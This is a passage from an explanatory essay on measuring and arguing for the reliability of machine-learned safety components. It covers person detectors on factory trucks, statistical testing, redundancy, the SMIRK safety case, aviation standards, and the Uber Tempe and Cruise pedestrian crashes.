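dangerous failures per hour = demands per hour × chance that the detector misses the person until it is too late to stop

Engineers can't get either number from an accuracy score. The first depends on the factory, and they can measure the second only on whole encounters, by recording whether the detector reported the person in time.

Measuring it in service is also difficult, because if the truck brakes and nobody is hurt, the braking may or may not have been needed to protect someone. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts use the recorded positions and speeds to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and warn that the reconstruction depends on the model used.

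### The network, the factory and the test can all change

All these calculations assume that test conditions resemble those in use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has a reliability only in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. Even a small change in how often each situation arises can greatly affect a learned detector's failure rate.

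Suppose the truck's detector misses one person in 100,000 in well-lit aisles and one in 100 in dim corners. In summer, one demand in 1,000 happens in a dim corner, so the detector misses about one person in 50,000 overall, a tenth of the rate the factory allows. In winter, one demand in 20 happens in a dim corner, and the same detector misses about one person in 2,000, which is 2.5 times the allowed rate. A properly run test in July would therefore give a failure rate that no longer held in December.

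Engineers call the frequencies of the different situations the operational profile. One remedy is to test the component in each situation separately and weight the estimated failure probabilities by this profile. If the owner later changes the lighting, only the weights need to change. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes this method for learned components in vehicles, with data collected in shadow mode, in which the detector runs on the vehicle but has no influence on it. A forklift with a human driver could run the truck's detector in shadow mode for months without any added danger. The developer would still need another way to identify people the detector missed, and workers may behave differently around a forklift they know has a driver.

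The profile matters less if engineers test every situation to the full target. With 15,000 failure-free demands in lit aisles and 15,000 in dim corners, the one-in-5,000 limit holds in either season. But a factory with 50 relevant situations would then need 750,000 demands, and any situation that nobody listed would go untested. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes a way to certify that the failure probability stays below a limit without access to the network's internals. The certificate covers only inputs within a predefined domain, so something else has to detect at run time when the truck has left that domain.

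Retraining is a bigger problem because it changes what the engineers tested. Littlewood and Strigini observed that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, and that only a long run afterwards could give confidence in a fix. A programmer can at least show which lines a fix changed, whereas retraining may alter every parameter in the network. Salako and Muhammad therefore say their results apply only between significant updates, and they count both further training and a change of threshold as updates.

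This limits what a company can claim from operation. If it retrains the detector every three months, a fleet of 1,000 trucks running day and night gathers about 2.2 million hours with each version. If the detector never fails in that time, the company can claim a failure rate below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is in SIL 1. Claiming SIL 2 would take four months without a failure, so the company would have to retrain less often or run more trucks.

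Engineers can recover part of the loss by running the new network on recordings of every image that the old one saw and checking whether it finds the same people. This works better for a detector than for a whole driving system, because the detector's answer doesn't change the image it was given. But the recordings become less useful as a test the more they are reused. If engineers choose between several retrained networks by their results on the same recordings, the best score is partly luck, and if they add the missed people to the training data, they can no longer use those images as a test.

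### Counting what the assessor already believes

The assessor usually knows something about a detector before the test, such as how carefully its developers worked. A Bayesian calculation can include that knowledge, but it needs a full prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini objected that such a prior can account for most of the conclusion. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that when tests produce few failures or none, invented details in the prior can determine the result.

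In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only the beliefs that she can defend. The calculation then considers every prior consistent with them and reports the one that gives the least confidence. Suppose she is 90% sure that the truck's detector meets its developers' goal of missing no more than one person in 50,000, and she wants to be 95% sure that it misses no more than one in 5,000. If the test has no failures, the least favourable prior puts 90% on a detector that only just meets the goal and 10% on one that is only just worse than the limit. After *n* demands, her confidence is at least

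0.9e^(−*n*/50,000) / (0.9e^(−*n*/50,000) + 0.1e^(−*n*/5,000))

This reaches 95% after about 4,150 demands, against 15,000 for the ordinary test. The saving depends heavily on her starting point:

| Confidence in the developers' goal before the test | Failure-free demands needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16,400 |
| 80% | 8,700 |
| 90% | 4,150 |
| 95% | none |

The last row shows the weakness of the method. It protects the assessor against details she never meant to assume, but not against overconfidence in the belief she did state, and 90% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini give a rule by which somebody who starts out ignorant about a development method, and sees it succeed in *n* out of *n* projects, should expect the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To reach 90% by that rule, she would need eight similar detectors that all met the goal, and establishing that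 they did would have taken a great deal of testing. The weak evidence that following a software standard lowers failure rates doesn't support such a high figure either.

Under CBI, if the detector misses one person during the test, the number of demands needed rises from 4,150 to about 30,000, assuming the assessor believes that even a very good detector would miss at least one person in a million. If she thinks a very good detector might miss only one in a billion, she needs about 65,000. Her higher opinion of good detectors makes the test longer because a nearly perfect detector would so rarely miss anyone that a miss is strong evidence of a bad one.

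Salako and Muhammad show that incomplete failure records can lead an assessor to underestimate how much evidence is needed. They consider a monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by failing to brake, and ask how much evidence would restore an assessor's confidence after one failure. If the monitor has made about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions before it fails, an assessor who knows which kind of failure occurred needs about 10¹³ more. An assessor who knows only that a failure occurred would calculate roughly a thousandth of that. If the assessor has ruled out a perfect monitor but can't rule out one that never makes a particular kind of mistake, no number of further correct decisions is enough. The numbers are illustrative, but the result is a good reason to log the kind of failure as well as the count, which takes little effort.

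They also test the assumption that decisions are independent. If the assessor has some doubt about it, her confidence rises with each success at first but later falls, eventually to zero. A long run without failures may mean that the vehicle has met only easy conditions, which would make the run weak evidence about difficult ones. In their example, an assessor who is nearly certain of independence can ignore this effect for a long time.

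CBI can also carry evidence over from one set of conditions to another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that has driven without failure in winter and now has to drive in summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, her confidence that the car fails in fewer than one scenario in 1,000 is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, the same increase that about 120 more summer scenarios would give. Further winter driving raises it by less and less.

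An exchange rate of about eight to one is better than discarding the old evidence, but the method covers a change of season, not a new network. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues name retraining as another change of context, and leave changes to the system itself to future work. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier research in which evidence carries over such changes if the assessor has grounds to believe that the new version is no worse than the old, but for a retrained network, the test was supposed to provide those grounds.

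### Making rare events common

Most hours of driving contain nothing that could reveal a dangerous failure. In a simulator, engineers can make dangerous moments more frequent and then correct the estimate for the change. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in one crossing in 100,000. The engineers make it happen in one simulated crossing in ten and count each resulting collision as a ten-thousandth of a collision. If a million simulated crossings produce 200 collisions, all after such a step, the estimate is 200 × 0.0001 / 1,000,000, or two collisions per 100 million crossings. At the natural frequency, the engineers would have to simulate 50 million crossings to expect one collision.

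It is hard to know which moments to make more frequent, because an accident usually needs several road users to do particular things over several seconds. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated traffic to find these moments in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns from rewards. Informative moments are so rare in ordinary traffic that the program learns hardly anything, so they removed the uneventful stretches from the training data. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, gives a driver running a red light as an example of the moments that remain. After this training, the simulated vehicles mostly behave normally but occasionally make a dangerous move at a critical moment.

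This made evaluation between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster. With that speedup, the 300 million hours needed to show a rate of 10⁻⁸ failures an hour would shrink to between 3,000 and 300,000 hours of simulation, which a company could run on many computers at once. Feng and colleagues also tried the method on a real car running the driving software Autoware, on motorway and city test tracks, with simulated vehicles around it.

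The estimate is only as accurate as the simulator. If pedestrians step out from behind vans twice as often as the engineers assumed, the true collision rate from this cause is twice the estimate, however many crossings they simulate. A scenario that the simulator can't produce, such as the man behind the mattress, contributes nothing to the estimate. Engineers can therefore use faster simulation to estimate the risk from the known part of ISO 21448's table very precisely, but not the risk from the unknown hazardous part. Salako and Muhammad raise a similar concern about the whole family of methods, which generally need validated traffic models or detailed failure data.

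Simulation is also hard to use for a person detector, because simulated traffic mainly tests how a car reacts to other road users, while a detector fails on shadows, fabrics and glare. To estimate how often the detector misses people, engineers need simulated images in which it misses them as often as in real ones, and they can confirm that only by testing with real images. This is feasible for common misses, but for a miss that happens once in 100,000 encounters, it requires most of the testing that the simulator was meant to replace.

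### How far testing gets at each SIL

IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, where it is least feasible. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that Part 7 of the standard itself acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way. British nuclear guidelines, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, went further and did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000, whatever its developers had done.

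Testing can more easily show that software meets more modest reliability targets. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case. It argues that they should do so where they can, because the British duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable depends on knowing how large the risk is. Ashmore doubts that measurement is practical in every case, and so doubts that standards will ever require it. A company that only follows the standard may then miss opportunities to reduce risk.

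A detector that faces rare demands at SIL 1 or SIL 2 looks like one of the cases where testing is practical. If the factory puts up the fence that cuts demands to one every twenty years, the detector is allowed to miss one person in 500, and testers can support that with 1,500 failure-free demands. At one demand a minute, the test would take 25 hours, or perhaps a few weeks if testers vary the clothes, postures, loads and lighting properly. They could therefore repeat it after each retraining. The test is no less valid for a learned detector than for a hand-written one, because it doesn't depend on how the software was made.

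With frequent demands or continuous use, a large fleet could show that the detector meets the failure target for SIL 1, and could do so for SIL 2 if the network stays unchanged for at least four months. Both require trucks that are already at work, so something other than the unproven detector has to keep people safe during the testing.

At SIL 3, the answer depends on how closely the staged demands match real ones. The original truck needs 15,000 staged demands and the city car needs 300,000, and neither number is impossible. A carmaker could pay for 5,000 hours on a test track, but it would have much more trouble finding 300,000 pedestrians who vary as much as the people in a city do. If one pedestrian in 50,000 wears something that hides them from the camera, a test with a few hundred dummies will probably never include that case.

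## Can a system be more dependable than the learned component inside it?

A system can be more dependable than its learned component if another safeguard can catch that component's errors. For example, clothing that hides one worker in 50,000 from a truck's camera may not hide her from a laser scanner. If the scanner detects her and can stop the truck by itself, the learned detector's miss remains an error inside the system and does not cause a collision. How much more dependable the system is depends mainly on whether the two safeguards tend to miss the same people.

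### A simple function that overrules the network

In the simplest design, a neural network sets the truck's route and speed, and a short hand-written program brakes whenever the laser scanner detects anything closer than the stopping distance. The network can't override this program. Engineers can specify, develop and test the program to SIL 3 in the usual way.

The override catches any mistake that sends the truck towards a solid object that the scanner can sense, whether the cause is a gap in the training data, a dirty lens or a bad retraining. But a scanner that sweeps a flat plane at shin height will miss an arm that reaches round a rack at chest height.

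The override also has to act in time. Suppose the truck brakes at 2 m/s² after a delay of half a second. It needs 2 metres to stop from 2 m/s, but 3.75 metres from 3 m/s. If the scanner reliably detects people only up to 3 metres ahead and the network sets the speed to 3 m/s, braking when someone is detected at that distance is too late. The override therefore also has to limit the truck's speed before anyone appears.

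Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a more elaborate version, which the German research institute developed for Hitachi in 2024 and 2025. A simulated robot arm had learned by trial and error to carry a workpiece to a target while avoiding a worker who entered its space in different ways. The institute surrounded the learned planner with an "AI Safety Envelope" of measures that protect, monitor and check it. In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each measure raised the share that ended safely, and all of them together raised it more than any one alone. The envelope sometimes intervened when the planner would have finished safely without it. Fraunhofer IKS, which is assessing its own design, calls the lost productivity acceptable but gives no figures for that loss or for the gain in safety.

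### Two detectors and the misses they share

The factory could instead fit a second person detector and stop the truck if either one reports somebody. Suppose each detector misses one demand in 1,000. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same person is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million

Now suppose that 5% of each detector's misses are of people whom the other misses for the same reason:

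0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005 + 0.0000009

That is about 5 in 100,000, roughly 50 times as many. Shared misses make up 98% of the total, so improving either detector on the people only it misses would barely reduce that total.

How much sharing is tolerable depends on the target. For the uses worked out earlier, two such detectors would need to keep the shared part of their misses below these limits:

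| Use | Permitted misses | Largest share in common |
|---|---|---|
| Factory truck, one demand every two years | 1 in 5,000 | 20% |
| City car | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Factory truck, one demand a week | About 2 in a million | 0.09% |

A second detector is thus a cheap way to make the original truck safe enough, but it may not be enough for the busy aisle. It also makes the truck less available, because the truck now halts for the false alarms of both detectors. With three detectors and a majority vote, the truck would halt less often, but anything that hides a person from two of them would still make the system miss that person.

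Redundancy works best against faults that affect one channel at a time, such as a cracked lens or a quirk of one network. It doesn't help when both detectors miss the same worker.

### Twenty-seven programs, and the same mistakes

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Engineers in the 1980s hoped that using separate teams would be enough to make the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at universities in Virginia and California wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and the researchers ran every version on a million random inputs.

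The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the measured rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Instead, this happened on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

Versions written at different universities could still fail on the same inputs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them, so using version 20 as a backup would not have prevented any of version 8's failures.

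The specification doesn't seem to have been at fault. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, several students tested whether the angle between them was zero but forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody, or that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

Knight and Leveson counted a version as failed if any of its 241 results was wrong, so two versions could fail on the same input with different wrong answers. A system that compares the versions might detect the disagreement and respond safely, as Swedish railway signals near Gothenburg did by turning red when two programs disagreed. The experiment also covered only one small problem. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it sharply, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight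 and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing the work. They had originally concluded only that the method may work, and that any calculation of its reliability has to include dependent failures.

N-version programming was always expensive, because three versions cost about three times as much as one. Language models have lowered that cost, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with generating many versions from one specification. If one model writes all the versions, they probably won't fail independently.

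Two neural networks may have even more in common than two students, since developers often train them on the same public images and build them to similar designs. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared which images different classifiers and people got wrong. Convolutional networks made remarkably similar errors whatever their architecture, while the errors of networks and people overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict. Person detectors may behave differently, but the result suggests that a laser scanner or a person would catch more of a camera network's errors than a second camera network would.

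Measuring how often two redundant detectors miss the same person takes as much testing as redundancy was supposed to save. About 3,000 failure-free demands on each detector would support a miss rate of one in 1,000. To show directly that the pair misses only one person in a million, testers would need about 3 million. The smaller tests support that figure only if the detectors fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at very low failure rates.

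### Dividing an ASIL between two elements

ISO 26262 lets a developer divide a safety requirement between redundant elements, which can have lower grades than the original. In the permitted combinations, the elements' grades add up to the original grade, counting A as 1, B as 2, C as 3, D as 4 and ordinary quality management as 0. An ASIL D requirement can become C plus A, B plus B, or D plus quality management.

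The city car's developer might therefore assign ASIL B to a camera network and to a separate radar detector. Each must meet the original requirement by itself. The developer must also show that the two are sufficiently independent, meaning that a failure of one doesn't cause the other to fail and that no single cause disables both. The developer must still integrate them to ASIL D.

Engineers looking for common causes of failure usually start with a shared power supply, clock or compiler. For two learned detectors, they would also need to consider shared training images, the company that labelled those images, and fog. ASIL ratings don't specify how many misses two detectors may have in common, so two ASIL B detectors that share 5% of their misses can have the same ratings as two that share none.

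The split into D plus quality management is the most tempting because the network then needs no ASIL, but it requires the other element to find pedestrians well enough on its own. This makes it the same as the override design, with the same limits.

### Monitors that need eyes

If a learned planner sends a robot arm towards a worker, a monitor can compare the planned path with the worker's measured position. A person detector is harder to monitor. If it wrongly reports "clear", the monitor can detect the error only if it can sense the person independently.

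One partial solution is to check the detector against its own recent output. A worker who was six metres away in one image can't have vanished a tenth of a second later. This check catches intermittent misses, but not a person the detector never found.

A monitor can also check whether an image resembles the training data. One way is to use an autoencoder, which has one network that compresses the image into a much smaller set of numbers and another that tries to rebuild the image from them. Engineers train both networks on familiar images, so the autoencoder rebuilds those well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the difference between the original and the copy exceeds a threshold, the monitor flags the image as unfamiliar.

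Such a monitor might flag fog, nightfall or a smeared lens. It can't be relied on to flag an image of a worker in a dark coat if the training images included many dark aisles, because the new image resembles them. It may also reject images that the detector handles well.

### Keeping the truck out of difficult places

The factory can also restrict the operational design domain. In the earlier winter example, one demand in 20 came in a dim corner, where the detector missed one person in 100, against one in 100,000 in lit aisles. Suppose a light sensor now stops the truck wherever it is too dark, and fails to do so one time in 100. Dim corners then add only

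1/20 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 5 in a million

Together with the lit aisles, the rate is about 1.5 in 100,000, well inside the factory's limit, and nobody has touched the network.

This works because darkness is easy to measure. No simple sensor can detect that a woman has picked up a sheet of cardboard, and no restriction covers a situation that nobody thought of. Each restriction also stops the truck from doing some of the work its owner bought it for.

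### AMLAS and the SMIRK safety case

Whichever designs a developer combines, somebody has to argue that the combination is safe enough. The best-known method for learned components is the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which provides a process for producing the evidence and patterns for the argument. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS covers supervised learning that finishes before the system is used, and that its safety requirements always concern performance and robustness. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, calls for a safety case for the whole automated vehicle. It lists topics the case must address and calls for independent assessment, but sets no minimum level for how well the vehicle drives.

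Companies rarely publish their safety cases. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published one in full for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a car simulator. They followed the six stages of AMLAS, which produce 34 pieces of evidence:

| AMLAS stage | What the developer does | In SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Defines the component's part in the system's safety | The car must brake if, and only if, it is about to hit a pedestrian |
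| 2. Requirements | Turns this into requirements for the learned component | Miss pedestrians in no more than 7% of images within 50 metres |
| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Three separate sets of simulated images |
| 4. Learning | Trains the network and tests it internally | A detector with about 7.5 million parameters |
| 5. Verification | Tests it on data that played no part in development | Engineers who hadn't built the network ran the tests |
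| 6. Deployment | Tests it inside the whole system | 76 scenarios in the simulator |

The operational design domain is tiny. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. The simulator had eight human figures, and each walked or ran through 616 scenarios. Borg and colleagues trained the detector on three of the figures and kept three others, a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, for the final verification. They used cones, cubes and other simple shapes as objects the car shouldn't brake for.

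When the radar reports an object less than four seconds from a collision, the detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks that the image is familiar, and a few rules check that the result is physically plausible. The car brakes only if every check passes.

SMIRK works the opposite way from the redundant truck, which stops if either detector reports a person. Its extra checks can only cancel braking, so the monitor can't make the car brake for someone the detector has missed. Borg and colleagues chose this design because a human driver can still brake for a pedestrian SMIRK misses, but can do nothing about a car that brakes hard for a traffic cone.

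### What the monitor did to pedestrians

The verification data show the price:

| Requirement | Detector alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Finds at least 93% within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses no more than 7% within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| No more than 0.1% false detections per image within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The detector alone failed the third requirement. With the monitor added, the system rejected every simple shape and met all three requirements, but it missed nearly 18 times as many pedestrians at close range.

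Most of these extra misses involved the construction worker, who appeared in 2,546 of the 2,762 pedestrian images that the monitor wrongly rejected. None of the three figures in the training data was dressed for road work, so the autoencoder may well have classed his clothes as unfamiliar. All the extra misses were within 50 metres. If his images were spread over the distances like the child's, the complete system missed him in about 8% of the images at that range, more than the average of 7% that the requirement allows. The child's miss rate at that range was only 0.81%, although Borg and colleagues examined children in detail as the most troublesome group.

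Once the monitor has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the encounter, so a later, clearer image can't correct a mistaken rejection.

The tests of the whole system look better. SMIRK braked in all 50 scenarios with a pedestrian, half of which were slightly altered copies of the other half. Two of the original 25 still ended in a collision because the person started too close to the car. The scenarios weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, 50 successes would support only a claim that SMIRK fails to brake for fewer than about 6% of pedestrians. The construction worker appeared in eight scenarios, and a system that failed to brake for him 8% of the time would pass all eight about half the time.

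Another requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the results use a limit of 3%. The complete component's rate was 2.3%, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. One of the figures may be a mistake, but the safety case concludes that the component meets every requirement.

Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance, not from a calculation of tolerable risk, and then checked that it worked for SMIRK. They also acknowledge that the simulator gives every pedestrian the same radar signature and provides few kinds of non-pedestrian objects, and that they switched the monitor off within 10 metres because it couldn't reliably tell people from cylinders at that range.

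### Do safety cases encourage people to see what they hope to see?

Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with the 27 programs, has also criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias. An engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and may overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Leveson would rather engineers tried to show that the system is unsafe.

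The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe after decades of service, and had missed serious dangers that a careful examination should have found.

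Haddon-Cave nevertheless recommended keeping safety cases and making them shorter, clearer and more focused on risk. Other defenders want the case to include the strongest doubts about each claim, and reviewers whose task is to refute the case. Both proposals seem sensible, though a reviewer paid by the manufacturer may not try very hard.

Defenders can also say that an explicit argument makes mistakes easier to find. SMIRK supports this, because anyone can compare its 1% requirement with the 3% in its results. But a secret safety case loses most of this advantage, and even for a simulated car, the companies involved were so worried about liability that the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what. The bias would probably exist without a safety case too, since a developer who fills in a checklist also wants to pass.

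### Aviation sets a ceiling

Aviation authorities set objectives that every applicant must meet and largely leave the choice of methods to the applicant. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of existing aviation software standards, when applied to AI, to the change from requirements-driven to data-driven development.

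The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed the idea of learning assurance to fill the gap. Applicants have to show that they have found and corrected errors in the data and the training, and that the network will perform well enough on inputs it hasn't seen. EASA sorts AI applications by the part that people play, from level 1, where AI assists them, to level 3, where it may act with little or no human intervention. The latest draft of its guidance, from June 2026, adds level 3 and reinforcement learning. Binding rules are at an earlier stage. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the agency published its first proposal in November 2025 and had yet to respond to the comments by September 2026. EASA plans a second proposal to adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation.

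The industry is writing its own standard through SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The seventh draft, presented in their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. It treats a network and the data processing around it as one "machine learning constituent", which engineers can assess as a unit. Its objectives become more demanding as the possible harm increases.

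Developers also can't use the draft standard for software above level C on aviation's scale, which runs from A, the strictest, down to E. Level C is for failures that noticeably reduce safety margins but wouldn't normally kill anybody. AMLAS has no such limit, so a developer can try to build an argument for a component of any importance.

A ceiling avoids some of the trouble with persuasive arguments, because no argument can qualify a network for level A. It may also exclude some networks that are good enough. The committee justifies the ceiling by the uncertainty that comes with new technology, and plans a second issue to cover more kinds of learning. In August 2025 it was still working through about 1,800 comments on the first issue and hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

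A person detector whose misses could kill would exceed the ceiling in rules like these if the truck relied on it alone. To use one, the truck's maker would first have to add a second system that can stop the truck, and show that the second system doesn't miss the same people.

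## Have driverless cars been dependable by this definition?

The Volvo that Uber used to test its driving software in Tempe, Arizona, had a second, factory-fitted system for emergency braking. Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. On the evening of 18 March 2018, with that software in control, the car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road.

Whether one death makes a system undependable under the failure definition depends on how often such deaths happen and on the accepted limit on their rate. Operating records that cover enough miles can show the actual rate, but not the accepted limit.

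### The last six seconds in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's own data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was doing about 44 mph on a dry road with street lighting. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software tracked her until the end:

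| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
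| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's way |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and the usual behavior of its class, so it expected a vehicle in a lane to follow the lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Plotted together, the positions would have shown her moving steadily across the road.

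At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer round her, but at 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. It had recognised the emergency too late to stop before reaching her. Even if the brakes had taken hold at once, the car would have needed about 27 metres to stop at 7 m/s², the hardest braking the software was allowed to use. At that speed, the car would travel 27 metres in 1.4 seconds.

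For the next second the software did not brake. Uber's engineers had built in this delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, and they expected the human operator to take over in a real emergency. They had also decided that the software should not brake hard merely to soften a collision it couldn't avoid. When the second was up, the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her 0.2 seconds later at 39 mph.

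The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She had looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent it. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

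### Which faults were in the learned component?

For the whole car, the failure was the collision, and the errors were the wrong classifications and predicted paths in its memory. Only one of the faults behind them was in the classifier, which was presumably a learned component:

| Fault | Where it lay |
|---|---|
| The classifier never settled on "pedestrian" | Learned component |
| The software discarded earlier positions at each change of class | Design |
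| Nobody had provided for pedestrians whose goal was to cross away from a crosswalk | Specification |
| The software waited a second, and would not brake hard just to reduce the impact | Design |
| Volvo's emergency brake was off | Design |
| Uber had replaced two operators with one and seldom checked the videos of them at work | Management |

A better classifier might have saved the woman, but so might a better system around Uber's existing classifier. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movements with its own emergency brake switched on. In 17 of them, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo has an interest in that result and assumed ideal sensors. However, the British testing organisation Thatcham Research repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard car of the same model either avoided it or slowed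 considerably.

Uber switched the brake off for technical reasons. Its radar used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and the car had no rule for choosing between two sets of braking commands. After the crash, Uber's engineers, working with Volvo, solved both problems.

No sensor or computer had reported a malfunction, so in the terms of ISO 21448 this was a functional insufficiency.

A single death is weak evidence of a death rate. Uber's cars had driven that test route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles if each trip was a full loop. American roads have had roughly 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Uber's rate is far higher, but it counts only the route where somebody died and leaves out the company's testing on other routes and in other cities.

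How the crash happened is better evidence. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and the software could predict such a crossing only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. The conditions for this failure were therefore common, and often only the operator could prevent the failure from killing someone. People are poor at supervising a machine that rarely goes wrong. In under a year, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones.

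Arizona had set no acceptable failure rate, but the car and its operator together would probably not have met any reasonable one. The system was undependable under the failure definition, and also under the trust definition, because Uber had no formal safety plan to justify trust in it.

### Cruise and the second movement

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. According to the IoT M2M Council's summary, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before the first collision.

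The taxi ran over the woman and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and began to pull over. According to Fortune (2024), the car dragged her 20 feet while she was pinned underneath. She survived with severe injuries. Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors from Exponent's analysis: the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car hit her, and where the car itself was.

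Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor bump, because a car that stops in a traffic lane is a hazard. Here, this safety manoeuvre added to the injuries. The other driver caused the first collision, but the dragging was entirely Cruise's failure. Even if a learned component misclassified the collision, the design was also at fault for letting the car move on that basis when it had just run somebody over.

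The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise's account of the order, one stated reason was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024) reports that the state's utilities commission also suspended Cruise's permits. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives, cancelled its expansion and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

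Cruise also hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to review its dealings with regulators. The firm found no proof that anybody had meant to mislead them, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Employees had played, or tried to play, a video that included the dragging, but connection problems kept some officials from seeing that part, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The firm criticized Cruise's leadership for being "fixated" on correcting news stories that blamed the Cruise car for the original accident, according to IoT World Today.

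The review was thorough in some respects but narrow. The software engineer Dan Luu notes in his outline that the lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but did not assess the safety of the cars. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients include both Cruise and GM, and that its report contains almost nothing about Cruise's interactions with GM.

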